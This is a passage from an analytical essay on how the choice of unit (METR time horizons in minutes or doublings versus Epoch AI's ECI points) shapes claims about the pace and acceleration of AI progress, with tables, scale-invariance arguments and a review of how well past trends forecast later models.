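Han and colleagues may well be right that an absolute scale is unattainable for diagnoses, business plans and other work where nobody can construct the right answer in advance, and C-test ONE offers no counterexample. But SepaRank doesn't solve this problem either, because on questions that nobody can check, it rewards solvers for matching the proposer's commitment, true or not. A model with a correct diagnosis that no other model accepts would lose points, just as it would if human doctors marked its answers and rejected the diagnosis.

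## What the choice of unit does to claims about the pace of progress

People use these scales to measure how fast AI is improving as well as to compare systems, and the measured pace depends heavily on the unit. The table below shows four models on two scales. The first three time horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The ECI values are the ones Epoch AI used in September 2026. The pace in each row covers the time since the model above it.

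| Model | Release | Time horizon | Pace in minutes | ECI | Pace in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | | 126.2 | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 56 a year | 147.1 | 10.0 a year |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 300 a year | 150.0 | 9.5 a year |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 minutes | 1,010 a year | 155.0 | 10.0 a year |

Progress was 18 times as fast in the last six months as in the first two years when measured in minutes of time horizon, but the pace hardly changed when measured in ECI points. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a gain of about 4.1 ECI points between GPT-4 and o3, 3.6 between o3 and GPT-5, and 2.8 in the last step. Because these numbers are fairly similar, linear growth in ECI points corresponds to roughly exponential growth in minutes.

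The last step isn't strictly comparable with the others, because only Opus 4.6's value includes METR's March 2026 correction. If that correction lowered GPT-5's horizon by 20%, each doubling of the horizon in the last step would correspond to only 2.4 points.

The number of ECI points per doubling of METR's time horizon also depends on METR's choice of tasks. When the ECI came out, Epoch AI estimated that a doubling corresponded to about 5 points. In January 2026, METR's new task collection lowered GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes. These models are 24 ECI points apart, which works out to 5.1 points per doubling with the old horizons and 4.0 with the new ones.

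Average scores on METR's own test give a third picture. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists the averages on METR's older tasks as 36% for GPT-4, 65% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 5 minutes to almost 5 hours, while the score rose by about 7 percentage points per doubling of the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that, under METR's assumptions, the horizon may add little information to plain accuracy. However, the horizon's spacing comes from human working times, and that spacing produces the exponential curve.

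### Why speed requires equal steps

A growth rate compares distances between models, so it means little unless one unit represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Some critics argue that AI capability has no good vertical axis for this reason. They say researchers have to assume a curve, as in item response theory (IRT), to get from test results to an underlying ability. They add that getting from that ability to what we care about takes a second conversion, and nobody knows its shape.

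Suppose a company wants a model to handle insurance claims. Raising its accuracy from 80% to 90% may be worth little if an employee still has to check every claim, but going from 90% to 99.9% may remove the need for checking and save most of the cost. For suggesting ideas for experiments, a model that is right one time in ten may already provide most of the benefit. Equal gains in ability can therefore add very different amounts of usefulness, and the pattern differs between uses.

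The choice of scale can also change which of two advances looks larger. On METR's older tasks, the horizon was 0.15 minutes for a GPT-3 model, 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. The advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 25 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 when measured in minutes, but slightly smaller when measured in doublings (4.7 against 5.2). Epoch AI compared the same two advances on benchmarks prominent in each period and found dramatic gains both times, but noted that there is no single objective measure of long-term improvement.

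Taking minutes as a direct measure of capability would imply, strangely, that AI advanced more in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 than in all the decades before GPT-5, because the horizon grew by 505 minutes, more than twice GPT-5's entire horizon. Human working times may multiply as tasks get harder. METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, but few would call the maintainers 18 times as capable. This is a reason to prefer doublings to minutes, though it relies on our intuitions about capability and doesn't establish that doublings are equal steps.

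### Was there an acceleration in 2024?

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, with the most likely break in April 2024. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The analysis compared this fit only with a single straight line, not with smooth exponential growth.

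Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight growth curves on four measures. The ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks showed strong evidence of acceleration. On these three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that Epoch AI suggests has not been a focus of recent training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

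Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's horizons before running this test, so "acceleration" there means that the doubling time became shorter. Measured in minutes, the horizon accelerates even if the doubling time is constant. METR's doubling time was 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On the older tasks, the last two figures were 165 and 109 days, so part of the apparent speed comes from the change of tasks.

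Agreement between several measures is some evidence for a real change, but the measures may share a distortion. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning appeared around the same time as reasoning models. If these benchmarks separate models more sharply than the statistical model allows for, steady progress will look like acceleration. The mathematics index also shares benchmarks with the ECI, such as FrontierMath. Epoch AI cautions that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their training.

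More data on the same scale can't settle the matter, because we can turn any rising trend into a straight line by changing the scale. For example, we could replace each ECI value with the date on which a model first reached it, so that 150 becomes "August 2025". The models would stay in the same order, but the best ones would advance by exactly one year per year. Nobody would use this scale to study progress, but rejecting it requires a reason to think that ECI points are closer to equal steps of capability than calendar dates are.

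The same problem affects attempts to detect AI speeding up its own development. In simulations, Epoch AI's method reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But the simulated capabilities were built with equal steps, so the simulations don't test whether the real ECI has equal steps. Globaia reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The benchmark trend in that assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

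### Claims that survive a change of scale

Despite the objection, a statement about progress is still meaningful if it depends only on how the models rank and when they appeared.

Stretching the scale does not change how long a model stays in the lead or how often the lead changes. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. The lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. But these figures depend on how companies time their releases, since a developer that splits one large improvement into five releases can produce five changes of lead.

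We can also measure progress by the date when an AI system first solves a particular problem or passes a fixed score, and the distance between two developers in months. The first Anthropic model with a higher ECI than OpenAI's o3 was Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months after o3. This lag would be the same on any relabelled ECI that kept the models in the same order. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had come within 0.1 points of o3 two months earlier, so a tiny measurement error could shorten the lag to five and a half months.

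A claim that survives a change of labels may still not survive a new measurement. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in Epoch AI's earlier data, but GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1 in the September 2026 values. The ECI and the time horizon also aren't perfect relabellings of each other. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have practically the same ECI, but their horizons in METR's table are 214 and 320 minutes. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so this difference may be noise.

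Whether one model is "twice as capable" as another depends on the unit. GPT-5's time horizon is 1.8 times that of o3, but its ECI is only 1.02 times as high, and the ECI's zero is arbitrary. The claim that the pace of progress has doubled doesn't depend on where zero is. It still holds after a switch from one interval scale to another, like the switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not after a switch from minutes to doublings.

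One kind of acceleration claim doesn't depend on a capability scale with equal steps. Suppose a laboratory would need twelve months to build a model without help from AI and six months with it. AI then halves the time, whatever capability score we give the model, because the laboratory builds the same model either way. But nobody observes the laboratory working without AI, so someone has to estimate how long it would have taken.

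### Units with a meaning of their own

Researchers can reply that they don't need a single true scale of capability if they choose a unit that matters for its own sake. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so someone who wants to know how much paid work a model could replace has a reason to treat equal numbers of minutes as equal steps. For this purpose, exponential growth in minutes would be real and important even if "intelligence" grew linearly.

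The reply is weaker near the top of METR's scale, where most task lengths are estimates. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January collection. It has since estimated that 80% of such estimates lie within a factor of four of the true length. When a METR researcher tried other reasonable curves for the success rate, recent models' horizons fell by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few of them.

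In one test, the researcher changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length. Changes in the horizon estimate affect a model's lead proportionally more in minutes than in doublings. Using a horizon of 7 hours and 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 instead of 12 hours shrinks its lead over GPT-5 from 505 minutes to 217, or from 1.7 doublings to 1.0.

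Bits of search, the unit of C-test ONE, also have a meaning outside the test, since each bit doubles the work of a blind search. But a rise from 80 to 160 bits can be described as twice as many bits or about 10<sup>24</sup> times as much search, and we still have to decide which description matters. What customers pay for a better model is also meaningful but has a similar limitation, since it changes with competitors' prices even if the model stays the same.

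### How well the trends have predicted later models

A second reply is to judge a scale by its usefulness for prediction. If a simple trend on some scale keeps forecasting new models' results correctly, that is a reason to use the scale, even if its steps have no deeper justification.

The test of eight growth curves comes close to such a record. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted the curves to early models, predicted the later ones, then added the next model and repeated the process. It mainly compared the curves by their prediction errors over the following six months. Several accelerating curves did about as well as fitting a separate line for reasoning models, so the data don't determine a precise growth rate. Epoch AI also chose the curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had changed the trend, whereas a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to fit a separate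 line for them.

We can also extend old trends and compare them with what happened. New records arrive in jumps, so a forecast's accuracy depends on the day we check it. At the end of 2025, the highest ECI in Epoch AI's data was Gemini 3 Pro's 154.0. Adding 15.5 points a year gives 162.6 for 9 June 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 came out with an ECI of 162.5. By mid-August the forecast had risen to 165.3, while the best score was still 162.5.

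METR's original trend was less accurate. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. At that pace, a model would have reached 12 hours in January 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about a year earlier. If its horizon was instead the lower estimate of 7 hours and 11 minutes, it would still have been about seven months ahead of the trend.

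This doesn't make the ECI the better scale, because its forecast started after the acceleration. A forecast from April 2024 at the earlier pace of 8.3 points a year would have put o3's score about 16 months too late. Forecasts on both scales were reasonable while a trend lasted but missed the most important change. Expressing the errors in months allows a fair comparison, since ECI points and minutes have no common unit.

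Some predictions are still open. *METR time horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's January tasks can't test this well, because the best models have reached the top of the range the tasks can measure. Epoch AI's trend gives an ECI of 169.9 for a record-setting model at the end of 2026, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.3, which spans about eight or nine months of progress. Anyone checking that forecast will also need to account for how the scale may have changed, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report of 4 November 2026 on moving the ECI to a new statistical method.
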